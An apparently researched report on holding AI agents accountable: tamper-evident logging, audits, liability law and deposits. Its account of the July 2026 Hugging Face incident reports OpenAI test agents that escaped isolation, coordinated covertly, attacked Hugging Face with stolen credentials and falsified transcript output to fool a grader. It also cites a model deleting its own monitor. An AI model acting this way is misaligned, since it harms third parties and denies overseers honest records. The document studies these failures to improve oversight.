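Log entries have to be specific. Ten thousand entries reading "filed a claim" would not help the shop work out which claims were false. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that a draft IETF standard requires logs to include the action an agent requested, but not details such as the recipient of an e-mail.

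Zhao uses an invented case to show how an auditor might check permissions. A firm states that a person approves every e-mail its agent sends outside the company, but its written policy requires approval only for attachments. Before the agent sends one, a person must approve a permission naming the recipient and the file. The auditor compares the agent's own log with the logs of the server that issues permissions and the gateway that delivers the mail.

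For one e-mail, all three logs agree. For another, sent to a press address, the agent's log shows that someone clicked "confirm" in a chat window, but the server's log contains no permission. If the server's log is complete, that e-mail disproves the firm's statement. For a third e-mail, the firm has lost the server's log for that hour, so the auditor should report that nobody can tell whether the agent had permission. Confirming the firm's statement would take much more work, because the auditor would have to match every e-mail to a permission. Even then, the logs wouldn't show whether the person who approved an e-mail understood what they were approving.

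### Making later changes visible

The customer might edit his agent's log once the shop complains. A tamper-evident log makes such changes visible:

1. The logging program computes a hash of each entry. Changing a single character of the entry produces a different hash.
2. The program includes that hash in the next entry, so each hash depends on everything before it.
3. At regular intervals, the program signs the latest hash and deposits it with someone else, such as a public timestamping service.
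4. An investigator later recalculates the hashes from the log and compares the result with the deposited one.

If the customer changes entry 40 of 1,000, every hash from the 40th onwards changes. He can recalculate them to make the log consistent again, but the last hash will no longer match the deposit. Without a deposit, nobody could detect the rewrite. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the related point that a log kept entirely by the operator still requires others to trust the operator. The deposit reveals almost nothing about the log's contents.

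Deposits have to be frequent when agents work fast. An agent that files a claim every ten seconds files 360 an hour. If its owner deposits a hash only once an hour, the owner could rewrite all of them before the next deposit.

### False and missing entries

A tamper-evident log protects only the events recorded in it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes one such system and states that it does not guarantee that every event reaches the log.

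Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this weakness on the harness, the program that passes messages between a model and its tools and usually writes the log. They made one harness falsify its log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain of hashes passed verification in all 28 runs.

Logs can also be unintentionally incomplete. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, omitted from its logs actions that the model had requested, because it rejected some of the model's replies without recording the replies or the rejections. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

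Careful reading is a poor substitute for such a check. In one test, researchers altered one detail in each of 115 records. One AI reader flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, deciding by majority in groups of three, caught 37% of the altered records.

A second record worked much better. Dai and colleagues logged the programs the harness ran and its traffic with the model, and kept this log out of the harness's reach. Comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The tasks lasted seven minutes at most, and the method assumes that whoever runs the second log is honest. Their log matched the model provider's copies of all 708 exchanges they checked. Someone who runs a model on their own computer has no provider to supply such copies.

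The shop's server logs every claim it receives, so the shop has a second record of the agent's actions. If the customer produces a log with 40 claims, the shop can show that 9,960 are missing. The shop has no record of the customer's instructions to the agent, but if the agent uses a hosted model, the provider may have a copy.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could hack software. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete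 as intended, and most seem to have been looking for information about how the test was scored.

Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 events from the attack, but it did not know which model was responsible when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The agents had used credentials belonging to uninvolved people, so the account names were misleading. According to OpenAI's technical report, the two companies made the connection on 20 July by comparing what they had found. OpenAI had recovered credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced, and Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server.

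Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. At first they had about 285 agent transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These covered only about 30% of the agents' activity. After the investigators pointed out the gap, OpenAI provided a much fuller set, bringing the total to about 1,300.

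To test the fuller set, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the action that had posted each one. They found the exact action for 93 and a likely sender for another six. They concluded that the set covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The test relied on the board as a second record, so it would not reveal an agent that joined the attack without using the board.

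In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had altered the output of their own commands, so the transcript showed results the commands had not produced. The agents were trying to fool an automated grader that they wrongly expected to read the transcripts. Every alteration that Wijk and colleagues found was a small, obvious test, but they could not rule out subtler ones. A tamper-evident log would not have exposed these alterations, because the output was already false when it entered the transcript.

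The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to check the time. In a test against known times, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was nine hours off.

Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made errors that the investigators took some time to notice, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. Hugging Face could not use commercial models to analyse its logs because the attack commands triggered their safety filters. It used an open model on its own computers instead, and finished in hours what would normally have taken days.

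### Which agent caused the harm?

The problem of many hands, familiar from public offices, arises here among hundreds of agents. One set up the message board. Another found working credentials and shared them, and later found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems. A third got much deeper into those systems and began assigning jobs to others. A fourth had spent days organising the wider effort to cheat on the test. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with this organiser, though it was not a main coordinator of the attack itself.

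A common test of causation is whether the harm would have happened without a given contribution. This test could clear almost every agent, because another agent could often have done the same thing. OpenAI reports, for example, that two agents independently got past the same barrier on the same day. But blaming all 700 participants equally would treat the agent that found the weakness the same as one that joined late and achieved nothing.

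People also contributed to the attack. On 27 June, OpenAI staff traced an alert to agents using an earlier message board during the same kind of test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI paused such tests after an outage in early July, then resumed them on 7 July, the day before the new message board appeared. A different decision on either date might have prevented the attack. It is harder to say that about any single agent's contribution.

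OpenAI ran all the agents, so nobody had to separate their contributions to know which company should answer for the attack. Separating them matters more when the agents belong to different people. Suppose one customer's agent posts a convincing story about broken goods on a message board, and 500 other customers' agents each use it in 20 false claims, costing the shop $200,000 in total. If each customer repays what their own agent took, the 500 owe $400 each and the owner of the agent that wrote the story owes nothing. A record of handovers would at least show where the story came from.

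Such a record is useful only if it correctly identifies the sender. Any agent on OpenAI's message board could post under another's name. Some began signing their messages after a case of accidental impersonation, but by the end of 13 July they had signed only 429 of roughly 63,000 messages. The investigators had to identify a message's author by finding the matching action in a transcript. Zhao's method for checking claims does not yet cover responsibility across chains of agents.

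### Who should keep and examine the records?

A third party that holds only the deposited hash can't read the operator's secrets, but it also can't restore a log that the operator deletes. A third party with a full copy could restore the log, but it would also hold a detailed account of people's private business. *Agent Flight Recorder* describes a compromise, a system that encrypts each entry and lets the owner disclose individual entries, which others can check against the deposited hash. The customer could show the shop the entries about its refunds without revealing his medical appointments. But he could also withhold an embarrassing instruction, and the shop would have no list of instructions to compare with what he disclosed.

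The main argument for a legal duty to keep logs is that an operator with something to hide may prefer not to keep any. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. According to Zhao, this duty applies from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular dispute, and an agent that files refund claims probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

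A duty to keep logs also needs a consequence for failing to produce them. Zhao leaves open whether a missing record should ever count against the operator. Holding it against the operator seems fair when they controlled the log and had a duty to keep it, but SWE-agent's omissions show that an honest operator's log can also have gaps.

Companies could also let independent investigators see records that they won't publish. Shortly after OpenAI disclosed the attack, METR proposed that independent researchers should lead or review investigations of the most serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The access it asked for went well beyond what its staff and Greenblatt received at OpenAI:

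| Access that METR proposed | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only, not the main model |
| Complete transcripts | Just over 90% of activity on the message board |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers |
| Search the training data | Outside the agreed scope |

Access to the models and their training matters because the right remedy depends on why a model acted. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused, blocking destructive commands until a user approves them may be enough, but a model that was deliberately evading oversight would find a way around the block.

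OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered, which excluded the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and could remove any non-public information from the report. To protect its trade secrets, it allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning in the public report, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it, but readers can't check this. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their judgement calls.

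Investigators with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back. One commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, calls for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. Experts quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* want a new federal agency to investigate AI companies. Such an agency could examine trade secrets without publishing them. Privacy would be harder to protect when agents work for customers than it was at OpenAI, where the transcripts came from tests. Investigators might read the messages of many people who had done nothing wrong.

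Investigations on this scale are also too expensive for ordinary fraud. The one at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of AI processing, twice what the shop lost to 10,000 false claims. In most disputes, the shop will have to rely on its own log and whatever it can get from the customer and the provider.

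## Who is liable for the harm an agent does

Once the shop knows who ran an agent and what it did, a court still has to decide who pays. Fraud is the easy case, because the operator lied for money and owes the shop repayment and a penalty. An honest mistake is harder, because several firms may have contributed to it and none meant any harm.

### One mistake, four kinds of liability

Suppose a small company, the operator, runs a refund service. Its users connect their shopping accounts, and an agent claims the refunds they are owed. The operator rents the agent from a provider, which built it on a developer's model. The agent misreads a shop's refund policy and files claims for 10,000 users whose goods don't qualify, and the shop pays each of them $20. In principle each user has to give the money back. But collecting it from 10,000 people would cost the shop more than it recovered, so it seeks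 compensation from the operator, the provider and the developer instead.

Negligence means harming someone by failing to take reasonable care. California's general rule, cited in the Legislature's analysis of *AB 316*, makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care or skill. The operator would be most likely to pay, for instance if it had never tested the agent on the shop's policy. The provider might have to pay if it knew of the fault but still rented out the agent. If all three firms took reasonable care, the shop bears the loss. American courts also often reject negligence claims from strangers who lost only money, so even a careless firm might not have to pay.

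Strict liability makes someone pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were. Courts reserve it for a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, and running a refund agent is unlikely to count as one. A legislature could extend it to harm done by agents, but would then have to choose which of the three firms pays.

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect in its product. The provider made the finished agent and the developer made a component, so either could be liable, whereas the operator only used the agent. But these rules mainly cover injuries and damaged property, and the shop lost only money.

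Employers are also liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer chose and supervised them well. This is called vicarious liability. If a careless clerk had filed the 10,000 claims, the refund company would be liable. An agent is neither an employee nor a legal person, so a court could apply vicarious liability to its acts only by analogy. The company would still be liable for a human employee who set up the agent badly.

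| Kind of liability | What decides the case | Who pays for the refund error |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Whether a firm took reasonable care | Probably the operator, or nobody |
| Strict liability | Whether a firm caused the harm | Nobody, unless a new law names a firm |
| Product liability | Whether the agent was defective | The provider or developer, but rarely for lost money |
| Employer's liability | Whether a worker did wrong on the job | The operator, if a court accepts the analogy |

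The users owe nothing beyond their $20, because they neither set up the agent nor supervised it. Someone who runs an agent on their own account is both user and operator, and would be in the refund company's position.

Claimants can plead more than one kind of liability. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), the plaintiff alleges defective design and failure to warn under both strict product liability and negligence.

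### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants from trying to avoid liability by arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". The law, AB 316 (now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code), applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff.

Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The ban removes one defence without making anyone newly liable, so the shop would still have to prove negligence or another ground for liability. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, what they could have foreseen, and the fault of other people or companies. The refund company couldn't blame the agent, but it could blame the provider or argue that nobody could have foreseen the misreading.

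The argument from foreseeability could bring back much of what the law excludes. The more freely an agent acts, the harder its particular mistakes are to predict, so a company could argue that the agent's autonomy kept it from foreseeing the mistake. A lot will depend on how specifically courts define what had to be foreseen. Even if nobody could have known that the agent would misread a particular clause in a particular policy, anyone could have expected an agent that handles thousands of policies to misread some of them.

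### What the EU covers and what it leaves out

The EU has instead extended product liability to software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still governs older ones. Each member state has to put the new rules into its own law. In *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), Januschewsky reported five days before the deadline that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

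Software counts as a product whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud. A company that provides an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and so does a company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The manufacturer also remains responsible for defects that appear after the sale if they come from software it still controls.

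The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court presumes the same if the product lacks logging that the law requires.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Nobody has to explain the inner workings of an AI system to qualify for this help.

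The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions. If several companies are liable, the claimant can recover the full amount from any one of them, and the companies then settle their shares among themselves.

The directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that they don't use for work. Purely financial losses, breaches of privacy and discrimination don't count by themselves. The refund shop gets nothing under the directive, both because it is a company and because it lost only money. If the same agent had wiped a user's family photographs, the user could claim the cost of recovering them.

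Three exceptions matter particularly for AI. A company avoids liability if it proves that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. A developer whose model failed in a new way would presumably try this defence, although member states may abolish it for particular types of product. A manufacturer is also exempt if it never put the product on the market or into service, which could excuse a laboratory whose experimental agents escape during a test. Free open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it non-commercially, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

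### The directive that the EU withdrew

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022 for claims based on fault, such as negligence. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, the directive would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused the harm. It did not limit claims to injuries and damaged property, so it might have helped the shop.

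The Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). A European shop that loses money because of someone else's faulty agent must therefore rely on national law, which differs between countries and usually requires the shop to prove fault and causation.

In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Jahangir describes renewed calls for liability rules after several incidents with AI agents, some during testing. But the parties that would have to pass such rules disagree about them, according to Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026).

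### What contracts do with the loss

Firms often agree in advance who will pay if something goes wrong. Contracts for business software commonly cap the provider's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. If the refund company pays $100 a month for its agent, the cap is $1,200, or 0.6% of the shop's $200,000 loss.

The cap doesn't bind the shop, which never signed the contract. The shop can still sue the provider directly if the law gives it a claim. But if the shop sues the refund company and wins, the refund company can recover only $1,200 from the provider, even if the provider caused the error. The refund company, the smallest of the firms, may therefore end up paying almost everything.

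Large firms pass losses on to their customers too. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves the losses its AI agent causes with the client. The EU directive forbids companies to limit their liability to an injured person by contract, but only for losses the directive covers. ActuIA points out that someone who buys a branded agent in Europe can claim without proving fault for an injury, but not for lost money.

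Providers have a reasonable argument for caps on their liability. Suppose each customer has a 1% chance a year of causing a $200,000 loss. Without a cap, the provider would have to add $2,000 a year to a $1,200 subscription, and careful customers would subsidise reckless ones. The operator also knows better than the provider what it will use the agent for. The argument is weaker when the fault lies in the model or the provider's software, because the operator cannot see or repair it.

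### California's suit against OpenAI

Contracts don't help when an agent harms a stranger, as about 700 of OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. A few weeks later, Stan (2026) reported in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that the law had no clear answer. The main American law against hacking requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when nobody told the agents to attack.

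California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, avoided this problem by suing OpenAI over its conduct. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, accuses the company of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. It also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", which addresses the argument that AB 316 leaves open to defendants.

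The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The reply may help OpenAI show that its precautions were no worse than its competitors'. But it also makes it harder to call the attack unforeseeable, because OpenAI could have planned for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

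The state wants a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of the 700 agents as one violation, the total would be $3.5 million, which is little for a company of OpenAI's size. If it counted the 80 losses of control instead, the total would be $400,000. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and change how it tests its models, which could cost the company far more. Hugging Face would still have to bring its own claim for the damage it suffered.

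### How much the law needs to change

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that making AI's creators liable for what they build is the best guarantee of safety. Relying on lawsuits assumes that current law makes these creators liable, which legal scholars dispute.

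In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that existing law copes better than its critics believe. His main premise is that AI agents resemble ordinary products in most respects that matter for liability. Many products cause harm that their makers didn't foresee, and courts have long dealt with uncertain causes. After a medical error, for example, nobody can be sure that the patient would have recovered with the right treatment. Some courts compensate the patient for the lost chance of recovery. If proper testing would have had a 40% chance of revealing the refund error, a court taking this approach could award the shop 40% of its loss, or $80,000.

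Herbosch recommends adjusting existing liability rules rather than creating a new system. For example, courts could treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, as they would a bad batch of steel. He accepts that complex and opaque systems pose difficulties, and he limits his argument to AI that performs specific tasks, describing anything more general as hypothetical. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, which divided up work, shared stolen credentials and organised one another, differ greatly from the spam filter he uses to explain machine learning. The medical comparison also works best when there is one doctor, one patient and many similar cases.

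Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that AI programs don't have intentions as people do, so a rule that depends on intention could let the programs' users escape liability. Fraud, for instance, normally requires the speaker to know that a statement is false. An operator could tell an agent to "maximise refunds" and never learn which of its claims were false. Ayres and Balkin would judge the agent's conduct by an objective standard, such as what a reasonable person would have done, and hold the people behind it responsible.

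Holding agents to an objective standard would close an obvious loophole, and courts already apply such standards to people. But the standard could still be set at different levels. A reasonable person might misread a refund policy once in a thousand times, and an agent with the same error rate would make ten mistakes in 10,000 claims. The shop bears those losses if the standard is human performance, but the operator may be liable for them if the standard is the best available agent, even though any person could have made the same mistakes.

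Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants a much larger change. According to Stanciuc, he told Bloomberg that an agent might do something a person would be prosecuted for, yet nobody would be responsible under current law. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes strict liability for developers of advanced AI, along with punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, even where the developer showed no malice. He argues that developers have the most control over the danger, and that the worst accidents would do more damage than any company could pay for. Because developers have too little reason to prevent losses they could never be made to cover, he wants courts to charge them for that risk when a smaller accident reveals it.

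Suppose, for example, that a flaw causes 100 accidents of $1 million each for every disaster that costs $10 billion. The developer could pay only $1 billion of the disaster's cost. The remaining $9 billion, spread over the 100 smaller accidents, comes to $90 million each. If courts added that amount to each award, the developer would be liable for the full expected harm and would have reason to fix the flaw after the first accident.

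A court would struggle to set the punitive damages because it would have to estimate the odds of a disaster that has never happened. If the true ratio were one disaster for every 1,000 accidents, the right amount would be $9 million instead of $90 million. American constitutional law also rarely allows punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation, and the $90 million award would be 90 times as large. Weil's reasoning is sound for dangers that cause small accidents first, but it is much less relevant to refund errors, which a solvent company can pay for.

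Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also finds essential gaps in liability for agents, above all for the developers of AI models. Her conclusion is partly compatible with Herbosch's, although the two sound opposed. Courts may have suitable concepts for judging an AI developer but rarely get to apply them, because the victim lost only money or can't show that the model was at fault. These obstacles are older than AI. A shop that lost money through a stranger's faulty spreadsheet would face them too, although an agent can act much faster, for example by filing 10,000 claims overnight.

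Bills in Congress reflect similar disagreements. Stanciuc describes one by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, a standard close to negligence. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make developers liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the *AI LEAD Act* describes a third approach, applying product liability to AI systems and letting individuals, states and the federal attorney general sue.

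### Operators who can't pay

A judgment doesn't help the shop if the person who owes the money doesn't have it. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). People are judgment-proof if they have too few reachable assets to pay the damages they owe, so the threat of damages beyond what they own has no effect on them.

Suppose the fraudulent operator from the earlier examples files 10,000 false claims and has a 7% chance of being caught on each. The expected penalties are $210,000. The refunds bring in $199,500 after the five cents of effort per claim, so an operator who could pay the penalties would expect to lose $10,500 and wouldn't start. But if a court can reach only $50,000 of his money because he has moved the refunds elsewhere, he still comes out $149,500 ahead, and would even if the fine were ten times as high.

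The same operator would lose money on a smaller fraud. Each claim adds $21 to his expected penalties until he owes $50,000, after about 2,400 claims. Every claim after that earns him $19.95 at no further risk, so the fraud becomes profitable at around 2,500 claims, if the shop doesn't block him after tracing the first one. An agent that files a claim every ten seconds would reach that number in about seven hours, while a person who spent half an hour on each claim would need 1,250 hours.

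Lack of money also makes honest operators less careful. Suppose the refund company has a 10% chance of causing the $200,000 error within a year, and a $4,000 test would reduce that chance to 4%. The test prevents $12,000 of expected harm, so it is well worth running. The table shows what each operator can expect to pay, including the test:

| Operator and rule | Without the test | With the test | Decision |
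|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay in full, strict liability | $20,000 | $12,000 | Runs the test |
| Has $50,000, strict liability | $5,000 | $6,000 | Skips the test |
| Has $50,000, negligence | $5,000 | $4,000 | Runs the test |

Under strict liability, the poorer operator pays for the test and may still lose everything, but under negligence the test removes its liability if a court accepts the test as reasonable care. Shavell concluded more generally that negligence can make people with few assets take care when strict liability would not. This is a reason for caution in extending Weil's proposal from large developers to the small firms that use their models.

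An owner can also become judgment-proof on purpose by running agents through a company with almost no money. One response is to let victims sue the provider or developer, who can usually pay. Another is to require a deposit or insurance before anyone runs such an agent. The EU directive also allows member states to set up schemes that compensate people when the company responsible is insolvent, though again only for the losses the directive covers.

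### Speed, small losses and foreign defendants

Courts are too slow to stop an agent while it is doing harm. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and California sued four months later. At one mistaken claim every ten seconds, the refund company's agent would run up a $50,000 debt, as much as the company owns, in about seven hours, and the shop would bear any later losses. Liability can therefore only affect what people do beforehand, such as how thoroughly they test an agent and how much they let it spend.

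Liability also works poorly when an operator files one false $20 claim at each of 10,000 shops, since none of them will go to court over $20. The shops could sue together if the law allows it and someone organises them. A public authority can do more, because it doesn't need each victim to act. If California treated each false claim as a violation, penalties of $2,500 each would total $25 million. But the authority would still have to notice the pattern, and an operator with only $50,000 couldn't pay more than that.

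The refund shop will find causation particularly hard to prove. The agent may have misread the policy because of a weakness in the model, the provider's instructions, the operator's settings or the shop's own unclear wording. Good records can narrow down the cause, but the firms hold most of them, and each firm has a reason to blame another. The EU directive makes causation easier to prove for a person who was injured or lost family photographs. It doesn't help the shop, which may have a good case against the three firms together but a weak one against any single firm.

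A defendant abroad may ignore a judgment. For products made outside the EU, the directive lets the victim pursue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU, and in their absence the company that stores and ships the goods. This works better for physical goods than for agents. When a European uses a foreign agent over the internet, there may be no importer, and there is no company that stores and ships it. An online platform that presented the agent as its own product could be liable, but only if it failed to name a responsible company in the EU within a month.

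### Where liability deters well

Liability deters best when victims can identify the firm responsible and the firm can pay. Large developers, providers, banks and retailers usually meet both conditions. They also expect to stay in business, so they can't ignore the prospect of a judgment against them. JPMorgan's contract terms suggest that such firms take the risk seriously, although the bank responded by passing it on to its clients. A law that makes a firm liable to strangers is harder to avoid this way, because the firm has no contract with them.

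The main benefit of liability is fewer accidents, because the firms it deters best are already unlikely to file false refund claims. A bank that had to pay for the $200,000 refund error would run the $4,000 test without a regulator telling it to, and would pay up to $12,000 for it. The bank might also withdraw a useful agent if the agent's mistakes cost more than customers would pay to use it.

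## Deposits and insurance

A court can only collect what an operator still has. A deposit avoids this problem because someone else already holds the money when the agent acts, and insurance avoids it because the insurer can pay. Deposits work better against cheating and insurance for honest mistakes.

### How a bond works

A bond is money that someone deposits or guarantees in advance and forfeits if they break a stated promise. The money often sits in escrow, where a third party or a program holds it until set conditions are met. Blockchain developers call a similar arrangement staking. If the shop required a $300 bond with each refund claim, customers would get the $300 back after an honest claim and lose it if the shop found the claim false.

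| | When the customer pays | What an honest customer loses | If a cheat has no money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | Before the claim | The fee | The cheat can't file |
| Fine | After someone proves the fraud | Nothing | The fine goes unpaid |
| Bond | Before the claim | The use of the money for a while | The cheat can't file |
| Insurance | In regular premiums | The premium | The insurer pays, if the policy covers the act |

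Liability policies don't normally cover deliberate fraud, so insurance alone wouldn't protect the shop from a cheat. A customer without $300 could pay a surety company to guarantee the bond. If the claim proved false, the surety would pay the shop and then try to recover the money from the customer.

### A $300 deposit on each refund

With a $300 deposit and a 7% chance of being caught, the operator forfeits $21 on average for each false claim for a $20 refund. A $300 fine is equally effective only if the operator pays it. An operator with only $50,000 within a court's reach could leave most of the fines unpaid and clear $149,500 from 10,000 claims. A deposit avoids this problem because the shop already holds $300 for every false claim it catches.

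The shop can keep a deposit without knowing who paid it. The 7% chance came from spotting 10% of false claims and tracing 70% of those to their operator. With a deposit, only the 10% detection rate matters, so the expected loss rises to $30 a claim.

To remove the profit, the deposit has to be at least (*g* − *e*)/*p*, the gain minus the effort, divided by the chance of being caught:

| Chance of catching a false $20 claim | Smallest deposit that removes the profit |
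|---|---|
| 5% | $399 |
| 7% | $285 |
| 10% | $199.50 |
| 50% | $39.90 |

A $300 deposit held for three days costs an honest customer about 12 cents in interest at 5% a year. A fee would have to be $19.95, nearly the whole refund, to deter the operator on its own. The greater danger to honest customers is a mistake by the shop. If it wrongly rejects 1% of honest claims, customers forfeit an average of $3 for each $20 refund they seek. At an error rate of 6.7%, the forfeited deposits cancel out the refund.

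Deposits also tie up a lot of money when someone files in bulk. An operator with 10,000 open claims must deposit $3 million. A pooled reserve could be much smaller. The shop expects to spot 1,000 of 10,000 false claims, so $300,000 would cover the expected penalties. (If it could penalise only the 7% of claims that it both spots and traces, $210,000 would cover them.) Chance typically moves the $300,000 total by about $9,000 either way, so $330,000 would be enough in almost every case.

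That holds only if the shop catches claims one at a time. If it notices a pattern and rejects all 10,000 together, the penalties come to $3 million, and a $300,000 reserve covers 10% of them. An operator who fills the reserve himself is as reluctant to lose it as he would be to lose separate deposits, but if thousands of customers share one reserve, a cheat keeps his $20 and loses mostly other people's money.

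### Deposits limit speed

If open claims cannot exceed what a deposit covers, the deposit also works as a rate limit. An operator with $50,000 can have 166 claims of $300 open at once. An agent that files one every ten seconds reaches that limit in 28 minutes and then has to wait. If the shop takes three days to review a claim, the operator can file about 55 a day on average instead of 8,640. Opening 5,000 accounts doesn't raise the limit, because it depends on how much money the operator has.

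*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) applies this rule to agents that change databases, code and cloud services. Its system, Recourse, allows a new action only if the operator's bond covers all open exposure plus the most the new action could cost. If the bond is large enough, the agent can keep working while people dispute its earlier actions.

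In a simulated database, Recourse left 2,470 units of harm that nobody repaired or paid for, compared with 5,000 for a system that could only undo mistakes. Slightly less than half of the reduction came from payouts, and the rest came from blocking risky actions. An ordinary escrow company following the same payout rules achieved the same reduction, so the only advantage of Recourse's blockchain was that customers didn't have to trust the company.

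Deposits also limit how quickly honest businesses can file claims. A refund company that always has 10,000 claims open would need $3 million in deposits, which costs $150,000 a year at 5% interest. The shop can ease this limit by reviewing claims faster. If reviews took an hour, $50,000 in deposits would support almost 4,000 claims a day, but someone filing false claims could submit that many too.

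### Bonds for e-mail and oil wells

In the early 2000s, the company IronPort ran Bonded Sender, a scheme in which bulk mailers put up a bond and lost part of it if too many recipients complained. In return, participating e-mail providers let their messages past the spam filters. Microsoft adopted the scheme for Hotmail in 2004. It later became a certification programme in which senders pay a fee and risk removal from the list. Because joining was voluntary, the bond helped honest mailers reach their customers but did not penalise spammers who stayed out. The refund shop can avoid this weakness by refusing claims without a deposit.

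In 2004, Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash proposed that e-mail from strangers carry a small bond, which the recipient could return or keep. The idea never caught on with the large e-mail providers, and it gives recipients a reason to keep honest senders' bonds. The refund shop would face a larger temptation, since calling one honest claim false would earn it $300, as much as 15 refunds. It could remove the temptation by taking only its $20 from a forfeited deposit and giving the rest to charity, or by letting an outsider decide which claims are false.

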